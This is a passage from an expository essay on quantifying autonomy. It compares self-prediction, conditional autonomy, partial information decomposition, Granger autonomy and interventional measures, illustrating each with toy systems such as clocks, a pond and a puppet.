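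In the system-environment loop, Biehl and Polani show that such actions are possible exactly when H(S'|E) is above 0. The number of alternatives limits the amount of non-heteronomy, so an agent that might do any of four things in the same environment has at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The definition also covers patterns like gliders, which can differ in the cells they occupy as well as in the states of those cells. Biehl and Polani leave open whether agents that can vary their extent this way are more capable than agents that vary only their state.

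By this definition, the memory bit, the coin and the toggle act, while the copier and the clocks do not. The memory bit never changes, but it counts as acting because it stays at 0 in some histories and at 1 in others while the environment is the same. A bit that is now at 0 can still only remain there. The definition therefore establishes only that agents in different states would do different things, which is weaker than the freedom to do otherwise that philosophers debate.

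The coin is also a problem, as Biehl and Polani admit. Their reasoning makes every truly random event an action, which they say is counterintuitive. They expect a good definition of an entity, or of goal-directedness, to exclude random events, though they acknowledge that random number generators can be useful for achieving goals. Non-heteronomy itself does not require the agent's own state to determine which of the possible things it does.

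A behavior can also stop counting as an action when other people learn of it in advance. If a woman decides to leave town tomorrow and tells nobody, her departure is an action. But if she tells her sister, and always does what she says she will, the sister's memory differs between the history in which the woman leaves and the one in which she stays. The two histories no longer share an environment, so leaving no longer counts as an action. Few people would agree that announcing a decision makes it less one's own.

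### Unpredictability as a requirement

Azadi makes unpredictability a condition of autonomy, claiming that for any truly autonomous system, some questions about its future behaviour have no general method of solution. This seems to be the opposite of measuring autonomy by how well a system's past predicts its future.

The argument starts from a definition with three conditions. The agent keeps internal states not fully determined by its immediate inputs, generates actions not fully determined by outside stimuli, and can read from and write to its environment. Azadi argues that such an agent, if it can achieve arbitrary goals, must be Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and storage. The agent's internal states act as the computer's control states, and the environment serves as its memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure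 can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so no general procedure can determine whether the agent will ever reach certain states.

Azadi then turns to computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run them or an equally long simulation. The standard example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which a simple table determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The next row is easy to work out, but working out the millionth may require going through all the rows in between.

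Rule 110 also shows that the two accounts are less opposed than they appear. Its present row completely determines its next row, which is all self-prediction requires. Azadi's outsider knows the agent's rules and exact starting state and lacks only a fast method of calculation. The outsider in H(S'|E) may have unlimited time to calculate but doesn't know the agent's state. A system can therefore be fully determined by its own past, unpredictable from its environment alone, and impossible to forecast far ahead without a step-by-step simulation.

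The argument relies mostly on the assumption of arbitrary goals, which the wording of the main theorem omits. A toggle wired to a lamp arguably meets all three conditions, since it keeps a state, its state affects what it does, and it reads one bit and writes another. But a table with four rows describes everything it can do. The proof shows how to build an agent that simulates a computer, but it doesn't show that every agent meeting the conditions does so. Azadi also concedes that the framework often assumes unlimited computational resources. If the agent and environment together have finitely many states and follow fixed rules, they must eventually repeat themselves, so an observer with enough time could answer every question about their future behavior.

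Azadi's formal definition of an irreducible process also contains a mathematical error. It requires the shortest program that produces the process's output to be about as long as the process's running time. But the process is itself a program of fixed length that produces its own output, so no process whose running time keeps growing can satisfy the definition. This doesn't undermine the informal idea of a process without shortcuts, but that idea needs to be defined in terms of time instead of program length. Azadi also denies autonomy to AI systems on the ground that they are confined to algorithms, which is odd because Azadi treats the autonomous agent as a computational system throughout the proofs.

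Nobody can predict the coin, but that doesn't make it autonomous. Under Azadi's theorem, autonomy implies unpredictability, but the converse doesn't follow, and a coin that keeps no internal state fails the first condition. In *Naturalizing Free Will*, Azadi likewise makes autonomy depend on a self-maintaining organization that harnesses indeterminacy. Other writers exclude randomness more directly. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* requires an agent's "will" to come from a non-random process inside it. Wandschneider (1998), in *Autonomy in Determinism*, argues that quantum indeterminacy cannot explain autonomy, which he considers compatible with determinism. He does keep a place for unpredictability, in that agents cannot foresee their own determination.

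The harder case is someone whose firm character makes her easy to predict. Consider a shopkeeper who returns every wallet that customers leave behind. Her neighbours would confidently predict that she will return the next one, and they would not think her less self-governing for it. Azadi could reply that the theorem needs only one undecidable question about her, which need not be about wallets. That saves the theorem, but then undecidability does not help explain the trait for which people would most naturally call her self-governing.

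The predictive measures have trouble with the honest shopkeeper too. If a customer leaves a wallet on half of all days and every shopkeeper under consideration is honest, the presence of a wallet completely predicts whether she returns one. This gives 1 bit of total predictability, 1 bit of information flow and no non-heteronomy, the same values as for the copier. Her character affects the measures only if the comparison includes shopkeepers who would keep the wallet. If half the shopkeepers are dishonest, and the system's state includes the shopkeeper's character as well as what she does, A* and A are both 1 bit, from the character, and J is 1 bit, from the wallet.

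This assumes that the neighbours don't yet know what sort of person she is. Once they do, the environment contains her reputation, and they can use it to predict her as well as she could herself. Her non-heteronomy and her A then both fall to 0, while A* stays at 1 bit.

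## Information the system and its environment share or produce together

Self-prediction still credits the shopkeeper with her honesty after her neighbours learn of it, while conditional autonomy credits her surroundings. The same choice arises for any system. Removing the noise term from the two budgets leaves two ways of splitting the information that the system and its environment together hold about the next state:

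I(S';S,E) = A* + J = I(S';E) + A.

The split into A* and J attributes to the system everything that can be predicted from it alone, and to the environment only what it adds to that prediction. The split into I(S';E) and A does the reverse.

Both splits follow from the chain rule, so they are correct for any set of probabilities. Two researchers with unlimited records of the pair of clocks could agree on the probability of every combination of S, E and S', yet one could credit the clocks' single bit to the system and the other to the environment. Both sources reveal that bit, and the probabilities don't settle which should get credit for it. The toggle raises the opposite problem, because neither source alone reveals its bit, but each split still has to credit it to either the system or the environment.

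### Four parts instead of two

Krakauer and colleagues address this ambiguity with partial information decomposition, a method that Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010. It divides the total into information unique to the system, information unique to the environment, shared information that either one provides alone, and synergistic information that only the two together provide. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate the last two with a pair of letters. A message is shared if both letters contain it in plain text, and synergistic if one letter contains it in encrypted form and the other explains how to decrypt it.

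Each of the earlier measures is the sum of two parts:

- A* = unique to the system + shared
- I(S';E) = unique to the environment + shared
- A = unique to the system + synergistic
- J = unique to the environment + synergistic

An observer who looks only at the system gets its unique information and the shared information, which add up to A*. An observer who knows the environment already has the shared information, so the system adds only its unique information and what can be learned by combining the two sources, which add up to A.

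The one-bit systems are pure cases:

| System | Unique to system | Unique to environment | Shared | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toggle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clocks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These values follow from the four sums as long as no part is negative. For the toggle, A* and I(S';E) are both 0, so the unique and shared parts are also 0 and the whole bit is synergistic. For the clocks, A and J are both 0, so the whole bit is shared.

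Subtracting A from A* cancels the system's unique information:

A* − A = shared − synergistic.

This difference is non-trivial informational closure, and it is negative when synergy exceeds shared information. The toggle's −1 reflects one bit of synergy with no shared information to offset it, not a negative amount of modelling. The difference can also be 0 when both parts are large. A machine that contains one of the clocks and a toggle has 1 bit of shared and 1 bit of synergistic information, so it gets the same value as the memory bit, which has neither. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, make this objection to the same difference under its older name, interaction information.

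Krakauer and colleagues interpret the difference as a balance between nature and nurture. Shared information is what the system already carries about its environment, for example through inheritance, and synergistic information depends on continuing interaction. But they also say organisms acquire shared information by learning, which most people would call nurture.

### One equation too few

Only three of the four sums are independent, because the double split gives I(S';E) once A*, J and A are known. The sums therefore can't determine all four parts. Someone has to supply a formula for one part, usually the shared information, and the others follow by subtraction. Classical information theory contains no such formula, and researchers have not agreed on one.

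Limits can be set without a formula. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, derive limits on shared information that hold whenever no part is negative. These imply that the system's unique information is at most the smaller of A* and A, and at least the larger of A* − I(S';E) and 0. Both limits are 1 bit for the memory bit, but they can be far apart for other systems.

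In the standard example, the next state records two independent bits, one from the system and one from the environment. For instance, a recorder might have two cells, one that keeps its random starting bit and one that stores the environment's latest toss. If the kept bit is 0 and the toss is 1, the next state is 01. The second cell's old content has no effect, so S can stand for the kept bit alone. The two sources together provide 2 bits, and A*, A, J and I(S';E) are each 1 bit. Given these values, the system's unique information could be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

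The measure that Williams and Beer proposed counts 1 bit as shared here, although each source fills one cell and so, intuitively, has 1 bit of unique information. For each possible next state, the calculation compares how much each source reveals about that state and counts the smaller amount as shared. The state 01 has a probability of 1/4 before either source is known. Learning either that the kept bit is 0 or that the toss is 1 raises this to 1/2, which provides 1 bit of information. The smaller amount is therefore 1 bit. The other three states give the same result, so the average is 1 bit of shared information. By subtraction, neither source has any unique information, and the remaining bit is synergistic.

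Harder and colleagues objected that this treats equal amounts of information as the same information, even though the kept bit is informative about the first cell and the toss about the second. They proposed an identity property: if the next state is a copy of both sources, the shared information must equal the mutual information between the sources, which is 0 for independent bits. Their own measure counts a forecast from one source as shared only to the extent that mixing forecasts from the other can reproduce it. Every forecast from the toss gives the first cell even odds, as does every mixture of those forecasts, so the shared information is 0 and both bits are unique.

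Ay, Bertschinger, Jost and Olbrich, who had proposed conditional autonomy, reached the same answer with Johannes Rauh by considering decisions. Under their measure, BROJA, a source has unique information if a person could make some decision better with that source than with the other. Someone who sees the kept bit wins every bet on the first cell, while someone who sees only the toss wins half of them, so the kept bit is unique to the system.

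Not all later measures agree. Of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare, 13 meet the requirement that shared information be zero in this example, and 6 do not. One of those six, the shared-exclusions measure, gives 0.415 bits. Suppose the next state is 00. Someone who sees the kept bit can rule out 10 and 11, and someone who sees the toss can rule out 01 and 11, so both know that the state is not 11. Ruling out one of four equally likely states raises the probability of the true one from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 0.415 bits.

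| Measure | Unique to system | Unique to environment | Shared | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harder, Salge and Polani; BROJA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

This disagreement comes from two ways of looking at the next state. If the state is a pair of cells, each source clearly fills its own. Renaming the four possible states A, B, C and D removes the cells, leaving two sources that each narrow four possibilities down to two. Critics of the identity property argue that information should not depend on names, so intuitions about which source filled which cell are misleading.

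### What this does to a claim of autonomy

If half of all shopkeepers are honest, this one has the same structure as the recorder until her neighbours get to know her. Her next state, made up of her character and what she does, shows both whether she is honest and whether there was a wallet, and these two facts are independent. Under BROJA, her honesty is 1 bit of information unique to her. Under the Williams-Beer measure, she has no unique information and shares 1 bit with the wallet, even though the wallet gives no information about whether she is honest. Whether something in her conduct counts as coming from her alone therefore depends on the measure, and BROJA's answer is clearly better for this purpose.

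But measures that agree about the recorder can disagree about noisier systems. The diner repeats his last order half the time and otherwise copies the strangers at the next table. Someone who knows only his last order can guess his next one correctly three times in four, and so can someone who knows only the strangers' order. Neither person has an advantage over the other in any bet on his next order, so BROJA gives the diner no unique information, 0.19 bits of shared information and 0.31 bits of synergy. Liardi and colleagues also describe a measure by Goodwell and Kumar that gives uncorrelated sources no shared information. Under that measure, the diner has 0.19 bits of unique information and 0.12 bits of synergy. So it remains open whether any of his choice comes from him alone.

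A* and A don't depend on how shared information is measured. If a formula gives one more bit of shared information, it also gives one less bit of unique information and one more bit of synergy, so the sums that make up A* and A stay the same. Researchers can therefore report either without a theory of shared information. Anyone who reports the unique, shared or synergistic part alone has to say which measure produced it.

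### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In 2020, Krakauer and colleagues wrote that the choice of measure "remains disputed". Six years later, Liardi and colleagues still find no consensus. They checked the 19 measures against about twenty properties that researchers have wanted a measure to have. BROJA had the most, 16, but it works only for two sources.

There is good reason to think no formula will have every property people want. Matthias and colleagues proved that, even with two sources, the decomposition cannot keep all three of these principles of ordinary mutual information: no part is negative, renaming states makes no difference, and a chain rule holds. The chain rule lets an observer decompose the information about one component of the next state, then about the rest, and add the results.

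The counterexample amounts to a system with two cells. The first keeps its bit, and the second records whether that bit differs from the environment's toss. An observer who starts with the first cell finds 1 bit unique to the system. The toss then determines the second cell, which adds 1 bit unique to the environment. An observer who starts with the second cell finds 1 bit of synergy, because that cell works like the toggle. Once the observer knows its content, either source reveals the kept bit, which adds 1 bit of shared information. So the system has either 1 bit of unique information or none, depending on which cell the observer starts with.

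For two sources, resolving this conflict may require giving up fairly little. Liardi and colleagues find that if one keeps Williams and Beer's original requirements, the chain rule is the only property on the list that known theorems rule out. However, no existing measure has all the other properties, and they suspect that more conflicts remain undiscovered.

The identity property also causes problems when there are three sources. This matters for autonomy because an environment often has several parts, such as a rival and the weather. Suppose the system and two parts of its environment each have one bit, any two of the bits are independent, and each is the XOR of the other two. The next state records all three. Each source provides 1 bit, but together they provide only 2, so some of the information must overlap unless some part is negative. But the identity property and free renaming together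 imply that no two sources share any information. Matthias and colleagues show that one of these requirements must be dropped whenever there are three or more sources.

Some researchers therefore accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation. The shared-exclusions measure, which Matthias's three co-authors introduced earlier, gives the toggle −0.585 bits of shared information. For example, when the system and the toss are both 0, the next state is 0. Seeing either bit alone is enough to rule out that both are 1. Only one of the three remaining combinations leads to 0, so this shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true next state from 1/2 to 1/3.

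This is a coherent account of what two observers both know, but it is less useful for deciding what belongs to a system. Matthias and colleagues point out that a related measure by Finn and Lizier gives 1 bit of shared information when the target copies one source and is unrelated to the other. The memory bit is in this situation, so it would have no unique information, although its next state depends only on the bit itself.

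Others change the framework. Kolchinsky drops the requirement that the parts add up to the total, and Matthias and colleagues reply that the result is then no longer a decomposition. Chicharro would let the names of states matter. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) defines redundancy by generalizing Gács–Körner common information, the entropy of the most detailed variable that each of two sources determines exactly. In its original form, this quantity is 1 bit for two bits that always agree but 0 for two that agree 99 times in 100. Liardi and colleagues recommend avoiding such jumps with noisy data. They also suggest that it is reasonable to expect independent sources to provide unique information when the sources are past states of a system's elements and the target is their joint future. That expectation supports the intuitive answer for the recorder, but it doesn't settle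 the diner's case.

### Which parts to count as autonomy

Even if researchers agreed on a formula for the decomposition, they would still have to decide whether shared and synergistic information belong to the system's autonomy. Krakauer and colleagues say that the decomposition resolves the ambiguity in attribution, but it only isolates the bits that the two splits treat differently.

The strictest option is to count only unique information. This is appealing because the environment doesn't provide that information and the system doesn't need the environment's help to provide it. But a system can lose all its unique information without changing. When a lamp starts to copy the memory bit, the bit's unique information falls from 1 to 0, and the shopkeeper loses hers when she gains a reputation. This option also depends most heavily on the disputed formula. A cautious researcher could report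 the range that the limits allow.

A* is the sum of unique and shared information, so the memory bit and the shopkeeper keep their credit even when others have learned about them. It also suits organisms that have adapted to their surroundings. Krakauer and colleagues, who use such sums to define types of individual, hold that a well-adapted organism shares a lot of information with its environment. It would be strange to say that a commuter loses autonomy by memorizing the timetable. But A* also gives the thermometer in the cellar as much credit as the commuter, although the thermometer merely follows the temperature around it.

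A is the sum of unique and synergistic information. The argument for including synergistic information is that what an organism does often depends on its own condition and its surroundings together. For example, a lizard may move towards the sun when it is cold and away from it when it is hot. If it is equally likely to be hot or cold, and the sun is equally likely to be on its left or right, neither fact alone helps predict which way it will turn, but together they determine it. Krakauer and colleagues call information of this kind regulatory. Leaving it out would imply that the lizard plays no part in controlling its own temperature. But J includes the same bit, so the turn counts in full towards both the lizard's autonomy and the sun's influence on it. A high value of A therefore doesn't show that a system depends little on its environment.

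## Predicting a system and causing its behaviour

The one-bit systems follow known rules, so we can calculate their probabilities exactly. Researchers who study a real animal or machine usually have only a recording, such as an hour of movements or brain activity, and may need a lot of data to estimate entropies well. The neuroscientist Anil Seth offered a more practical measure, Granger autonomy, in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010). It uses forecast errors instead of entropies.

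To calculate it, a researcher first forecasts a variable's next value from the past of some external variables. The forecast is linear, meaning that it multiplies each past value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, with the weights chosen to make the errors as small as possible. The researcher then makes a new forecast that also uses the variable's own past. Granger autonomy compares the variances of the two sets of errors:

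Granger autonomy = ln(error variance without the variable's own past / error variance with it).

If the variable's own past doesn't improve the forecast, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If it halves the error variance, the logarithm is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Granger autonomy is named after the economist Clive Granger, who used a similar comparison in 1969 to test whether one variable influences another. Granger causality measures how much an external variable's past improves a forecast based on the variable's own past. It therefore corresponds to information flow, J, while Granger autonomy corresponds to conditional autonomy, A.

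### A pond and a stream

Let X be how far a pond's level is above or below its average. From one day to the next, the pond keeps 80% of any excess or shortage. Its level also changes with the flow of a stream, E, which someone measures, and with seepage, which nobody measures:

X' = 0.8X + E + noise.

The stream and the seepage vary independently of each other and from day to day, each with a variance of 1. Multiplying X by 0.8 multiplies its variance by 0.64, so the variance v of the level must satisfy v = 0.64v + 1 + 1, which gives 5.56. Four forecasts of tomorrow's level then have these errors:

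| What the forecast uses | Error variance |
|---|---|
| The stream's latest flow | 4.56 |
| The stream's whole history | 2.78 |
| The pond's level | 2 |
| The pond's level and the stream's latest flow | 1 |

A prediction from the latest flow alone misses 0.8X and the seepage, so its error variance is 0.64 × 5.56 + 1 = 4.56. Adding the level leaves only the seepage, which has a variance of 1, so Granger autonomy is ln 4.56 = 1.52. A prediction from the stream's whole history misses only the past seepage, which fades by a fifth each day and has a total variance of 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + … = 2.78. Granger autonomy is then ln 2.78 = 1.02. Granger causality from the stream is ln 2 = 0.69, because knowing the flow reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.

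The drop from 1.52 to 1.02 reflects water that the stream supplied on earlier days and the pond stored, as a delay line stores old tosses. If the stream's variance increases from 1 to 4, Granger causality rises to 1.61, as expected. Granger autonomy given only the latest flow also rises, to 2.29, because stored stream water now makes up more of the pond's level. Granger autonomy given the whole history stays at 1.02.

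The pond's equation stays the same throughout, with a weight of 1 on the stream, so the size of a predictive measure is a poor guide to the strength of the mechanism behind it. *Quantifying Causal Coupling Strength* (2012) criticises mutual information and transfer entropy on similar grounds, and proposes another conditional mutual information instead.

### From forecast errors to bits

For Gaussian variables, which follow a bell curve, Granger's kind of measure and the information measures differ only by a factor of 2. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant. Conditional mutual information is the difference between two of these entropies, so the constants cancel, leaving half the logarithm of a ratio of variances. With natural logarithms, information is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Barnett, Barrett and Seth showed this for information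 flow in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, and the same steps work for conditional autonomy.

If the stream and the seepage are Gaussian, the pond's Granger autonomy of 1.52 corresponds to an A of 0.76 nats, or 1.09 bits. With the stream's whole history, A is 0.51 nats, or 0.74 bits. J is 0.35 nats, or exactly half a bit.

Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, add that a stationary Gaussian process of this kind has to be linear, so a more elaborate forecasting method would not improve the prediction. When the variables are not Gaussian, a linear forecast can miss all of the dependence between past and future. For the toggle, no weighted sum of past bits predicts the next state better than a constant guess of one half. The toggle's Granger autonomy and the Granger causality from its environment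 are therefore both 0, although A and J are each 1 bit.

Granger autonomy has a different problem in systems without noise. The memory bit's own past reduces the forecast error to zero, so its Granger autonomy is infinite. For the clocks, the forecast has no error even without the system's past, so the ratio of the two errors is 0/0. This matters little in practice, since real recordings contain noise, but Granger autonomy can't simply replace A in the small examples.

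### Evolved agents and groups of variables

Seth tested Granger autonomy on a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased it. He tested a companion measure, Granger emergence, on a simulation of flocking. Bown and Martin (2012), in *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, thought his results matched intuition well. That is encouraging, but the pond also has high Granger autonomy, simply because its level changes slowly. An agent's Granger autonomy could likewise rise because the agent moves more smoothly, so a fair comparison would check how much of the increase remains among agents that move equally smoothly.

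The original measure also handles only one variable at a time. Suppose a second gauge records the pond's level with a tiny error. Each gauge's readings then add almost nothing to the other's, so the Granger autonomy of each is nearly 0. But given the stream's whole history, the two together have a value of 1.02, the same as the pond had before. Barrett and colleagues use a duplicated variable like this to argue that a group can be autonomous when none of its members is.

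Their version for groups replaces the error variance with the generalized variance, which is the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix and measures the volume over which the errors spread. A rival version adds up the separate variances. The choice matters if, for example, one gauge is in centimetres and the other in inches. Changing one gauge's units changes how much it contributes to the sums, which can change their ratio. The ratio of the determinants stays the same because the change multiplies both by the same factor.

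Grouping also restores credit to the memory bit whose state a lamp copies, if the lamp counts as part of the system. But someone then has to decide what belongs in the group, which Barrett and colleagues regard as a further challenge. Barnett and Seth (2021) later developed a method for searching data for large-scale variables that behave like dynamical systems in their own right.

### What the data must be like

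Someone who knows the pond's equation can calculate its values, but someone with only a logbook has to estimate them. The standard method assumes that the process is stationary. *Quantification of causal interactions in complex systems* (Vančo, 2012) gives a weaker sense of this term, in which the mean and variance don't change over time. A pond that kept all of its excess water would violate this condition, because its level would wander further and further from where it started. Its Granger autonomy, given the stream's whole history, would be 4.6 on the hundredth day and 6.9 on the thousandth, so an estimate would depend on when the recording was made. The method is also poorly suited to an animal that alternates between absorbed and watchful periods.

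The researcher also has to choose how many past values, or lags, to include. The table below gives the pond's Granger autonomy for different lengths of the stream's record.

| Days of stream flow included | Granger autonomy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.03 |
| All | 1.02 |

Using too few lags therefore makes the pond look more autonomous than it is, but using too many causes overfitting, where the forecast fits accidental patterns in the data. Barrett and colleagues recommend including enough lags to describe the data adequately without overfitting, and point out that in theory some forecasts need infinitely many.

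Overfitting is worst in short recordings. Adding a variable's own past never worsens a forecast's fit to the existing data, even if that past is irrelevant. With ten lags and a hundred observations, a series of pure noise will have an estimated Granger autonomy of about 0.1 on average, although the true value is 0. With ten thousand observations, the estimate falls to about 0.001. Vančo describes the F-test, a standard significance test of whether an improvement in a forecast is real, which accounts for the number of lags and observations.

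Barrett and colleagues tested how much estimates of multivariate Granger causality vary between recordings of the same network. They simulated thirty random networks of eight variables, recorded each one ten times for 3,000 steps, and found little variation. They then used a genetic algorithm to evolve networks with the least reliable estimates. In the worst one, the standard deviation across recordings was 39% of the average. They call this low, which is reasonable for a network selected to give unreliable estimates, but it would be a large error for anyone comparing two similar animals.

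### The choice of what to record

Even a long, stationary recording can measure the wrong variables. Bown and Martin imagine a driverless car whose passenger is on the phone. From one second to the next, the car's earlier speed helps predict its current speed and the passenger's activity doesn't, so the car counts as autonomous. Over an afternoon, the passenger tells the car to go to a café, a school and some shops. A recording of these commands predicts where the car will be, so at that timescale the car no longer counts as autonomous.

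Bown and Martin's other example is a tape player that accompanies a live musician. The musician's playing doesn't help predict the tape, but anyone who has heard the tape often enough can predict the rest from what has already played. They doubt that denying autonomy to anything completely predictable would work, since a tape could hold an enormous variety of music. They suggest recording different variables, such as which tape is in the machine, whether it is playing and how loud it is. These describe the output just as well, and an operator controls all of them.

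They conclude that researchers need to justify their variables and timescales, and that knowing how a system works inside leads to better measurements. They also want researchers to probe systems actively instead of just watching them, which may not be enough, as the example of the clocks shows.

### Resetting a clock

The two clocks produce the same recording whether each reverses its own bit or one of them drives both, so a longer recording can't distinguish these cases. Partial information decomposition can't distinguish them either, because it starts from the same probabilities in every case.

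Someone who can touch the clocks needs only one tick to find out. Suppose both are at 0, and a hand sets the system to 1 without disturbing the environment. What happens next depends on the mechanism:

| What each clock does | System and environment one tick later | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Each reverses its own bit | 0 and 1 | They keep flipping, out of step |
| The system reverses the environment's bit, and the environment reverses its own | 1 and 1 | They continue as if nothing had happened |
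| The environment reverses the system's bit, and the system reverses its own | 0 and 0 | They keep flipping in step, with the phase the reset gave them |
| Each reverses the other's bit | 1 and 0 | Both stop |

The reset works because it creates a combination, 1 and 0, that never occurs while the clocks are in step. Each mechanism has a rule for that combination, but a recording of undisturbed clocks contains no examples of its use. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) makes the general point that observation alone cannot reveal how mechanisms respond to combinations of values that never occur, even when we already know which variables affect which.

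The last row shows that a test can destroy the behaviour it was meant to explain, since a single reset stops the clocks for good. It also shows that a one-step measure can miss a system's influence on itself. The reset doesn't affect the system's next state, but the system sets the environment's next state, which sets the system's state one tick later. Similarly, if a forgetful man follows yesterday's note to himself, a one-step test would miss the influence of his past on what he does.

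### The hidden controller

Prediction can also mislead when the recording leaves out something important. Imagine a puppet whose arm is either up or down. At each step, the puppeteer repeats her last decision nine times in ten and otherwise changes it, and the puppet's arm follows one step later. A researcher records the arm, and for the environment records only the audience's coughing, which is unrelated to the show.

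The arm's present position gives 0.53 bits of information about its next one. Since the coughs predict nothing, A* and A are both 0.53 bits and J is 0. By these values, the puppet is partly self-determined and fully closed to its environment. Recording the puppeteer's decisions would reduce A to 0, but A* would stay the same.

The same thing can happen with Granger autonomy. Suppose a second pond has no memory of its own, and a hidden pump sets its level each day to the pump's setting from the day before. If the pump keeps 80% of its previous setting and adds noise with a variance of 1, the second pond's Granger autonomy is 1.02. The first pond had the same value when conditioned on the stream's whole history, although its own water, rather than a pump, carried the past forward.

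Hidden influences can also create false links between variables. Vančo notes that when two variables don't affect each other but both depend on an unmeasured third, the analysis may wrongly indicate that one causes the other. For example, if the puppeteer moves a second puppet slightly later than the first, the first appears to cause the second's movement. Noise from a hidden source can also obscure real links.

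Barrett and colleagues extend partial Granger causality, which compares the errors in several forecasts to correct for unmeasured influences. The technique works only if a hidden influence affects all the measured variables about equally, as electrical interference might affect every channel of a brain recording. It can't correct for an influence that affects only some of the variables, such as a puppeteer who moves the puppet but not the audience.

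We learn more by resetting the arm. If someone pushes it down without disturbing the string or the puppeteer, the puppeteer still decides its next position, so the arm's position doesn't cause its next one. Resetting the coughs has no effect either, which shows that the real controller is missing from the recording. Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, uses a similar case against A*. If the environment determines both its own next state and the system's, successive system states may be correlated even though none causes the next.

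### Autonomy under intervention

Bourrat follows the interventionist account of causation, in which one variable causes another if changing the first from outside changes the second. The change must not affect anything else that influences the second variable. No real experiment fully meets this ideal. For example, pushing the puppet's arm may tug the string, and the puppeteer may then change her mind. A randomized trial comes close to the ideal by assigning treatments at random, which in a large trial makes them unrelated to the patients' other characteristics.

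A hat over a variable shows that someone has set its value. The interventional form of self-prediction is

Â* = I(S';Ŝ).

It measures how much the value that someone gave the system tells about its next state. If the environment's state is known and covers everything that influences both S and S', the necessary probabilities can be calculated without touching the system:

p(s'|ŝ) = Σ p(e) p(s'|s,e),

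with the sum running over the environment's states. The formula weights each environment state by how often it occurs overall, instead of how often it accompanies s. It needs to know what the system does in every combination of s and e that has some weight, so it fails for the clocks if the observer has only their record.

In the journal paper *Autonomy*, Albantakis describes the intervention for Â* as setting the system's states at their usual frequencies. A has a similar causal form, written Â here. For a single step, one can calculate Â by setting the system and the environment independently of each other, each at its usual frequencies, and then computing I(S';Ŝ|Ê).

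| System | A* | A | Â* | Â |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks, each reversing its own bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clocks, with the system reversing the environment's bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory bit with a lamp that copies it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit that copies a lamp with a fixed state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toggle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four arrangements of clocks and lamps have the same observed values, but intervention distinguishes the systems that determine their own next state from those that only follow. Under intervention, the two measures, Â* and Â, also agree in these cases, so there is no need to choose between them.

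They still disagree about the toggle. According to the journal paper's abstract, such interactions remain a problem, since neither the system nor the environment causes the result alone. The diner who either repeats his last order or copies the strangers is a milder case. His last order and the strangers' choice are already independent, so intervening does not change his values of 0.19 and 0.31 bits.

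The toggle is also a problem for Bourrat's proposed measure, which has the form of Â*. Changing the toggle's bit on any given occasion reverses its next state, so the bit is a cause by the interventionist definition. But the environment's toss is random, so the next state is 0 half the time whichever value someone gives the bit, and Â* is 0. A positive Â* is good evidence that a system influences its own next state, but a value of 0 doesn't rule this out.

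### Which states to set, and how often

When an intervention sets a system's state, Â* depends on how often it uses each state. A circuit breaker, for example, stays on or off until someone moves it. If 99 breakers in 100 are usually on, setting them to on and off at those frequencies gives an Â* of 0.08 bits. Setting them to on and off equally often gives 1 bit, although the breakers keep their position perfectly in both cases.

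Effective information is the mutual information between the state a system is set to and its next state, when each of its n possible states is set with probability 1/n. Albantakis interprets it as how much the system's mechanism constrains the system's next state, whatever the environment usually does.

Using the usual frequencies assumes that what matters is the difference a system's state makes under ordinary conditions. But those frequencies depend partly on the environment, so moving the breakers to a district with frequent power faults would change their Â*. Using equal frequencies instead assumes that every state in the description matters equally, even one the system has never been in.

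Equal weights do solve the earlier puzzle of the memory bit that has always been 0. Setting the bit to each state as often as that state usually occurs still gives 0 bits, since the bit is always 0. Its effective information is 1 bit, because that calculation includes what the bit would do if it were set to 1. However, the observer still has to list the possible states, and dividing the rock's field into smaller squares would raise the rock's effective information.

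A natural objection to effective information is that states a system never visits shouldn't count. British traffic lights go from red to red and amber together, then to green, to amber and back to red. With a random starting phase, A* and Â* are both 2 bits. The three lamps have eight possible combinations, four of which, such as red and green together, never occur in normal operation. Effective information still depends on what the controller would do in those four cases.

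Suppose one controller has a safety circuit that changes any of the four faulty states to red, while another would cycle through them forever. At an ordinary junction, nobody could tell the two apart. Yet the controller with the safety circuit has 1.55 bits of effective information, and the other has 3. The safer design scores lower because five states lead to red, which makes it harder to infer the previous state from the next one. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who, like Krakauer and colleagues, expects the machinery behind an individual to correct errors.

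The problem grows quickly with the size of the system. Thirty units that can each be on or off have more than a billion joint states. A recording of a million steps covers less than a thousandth of them, so effective information would come almost entirely from states outside the recording. Many of these states might be irrelevant to how the system normally behaves, just as the state in which every neuron fires at once is irrelevant to how a person's brain normally behaves.

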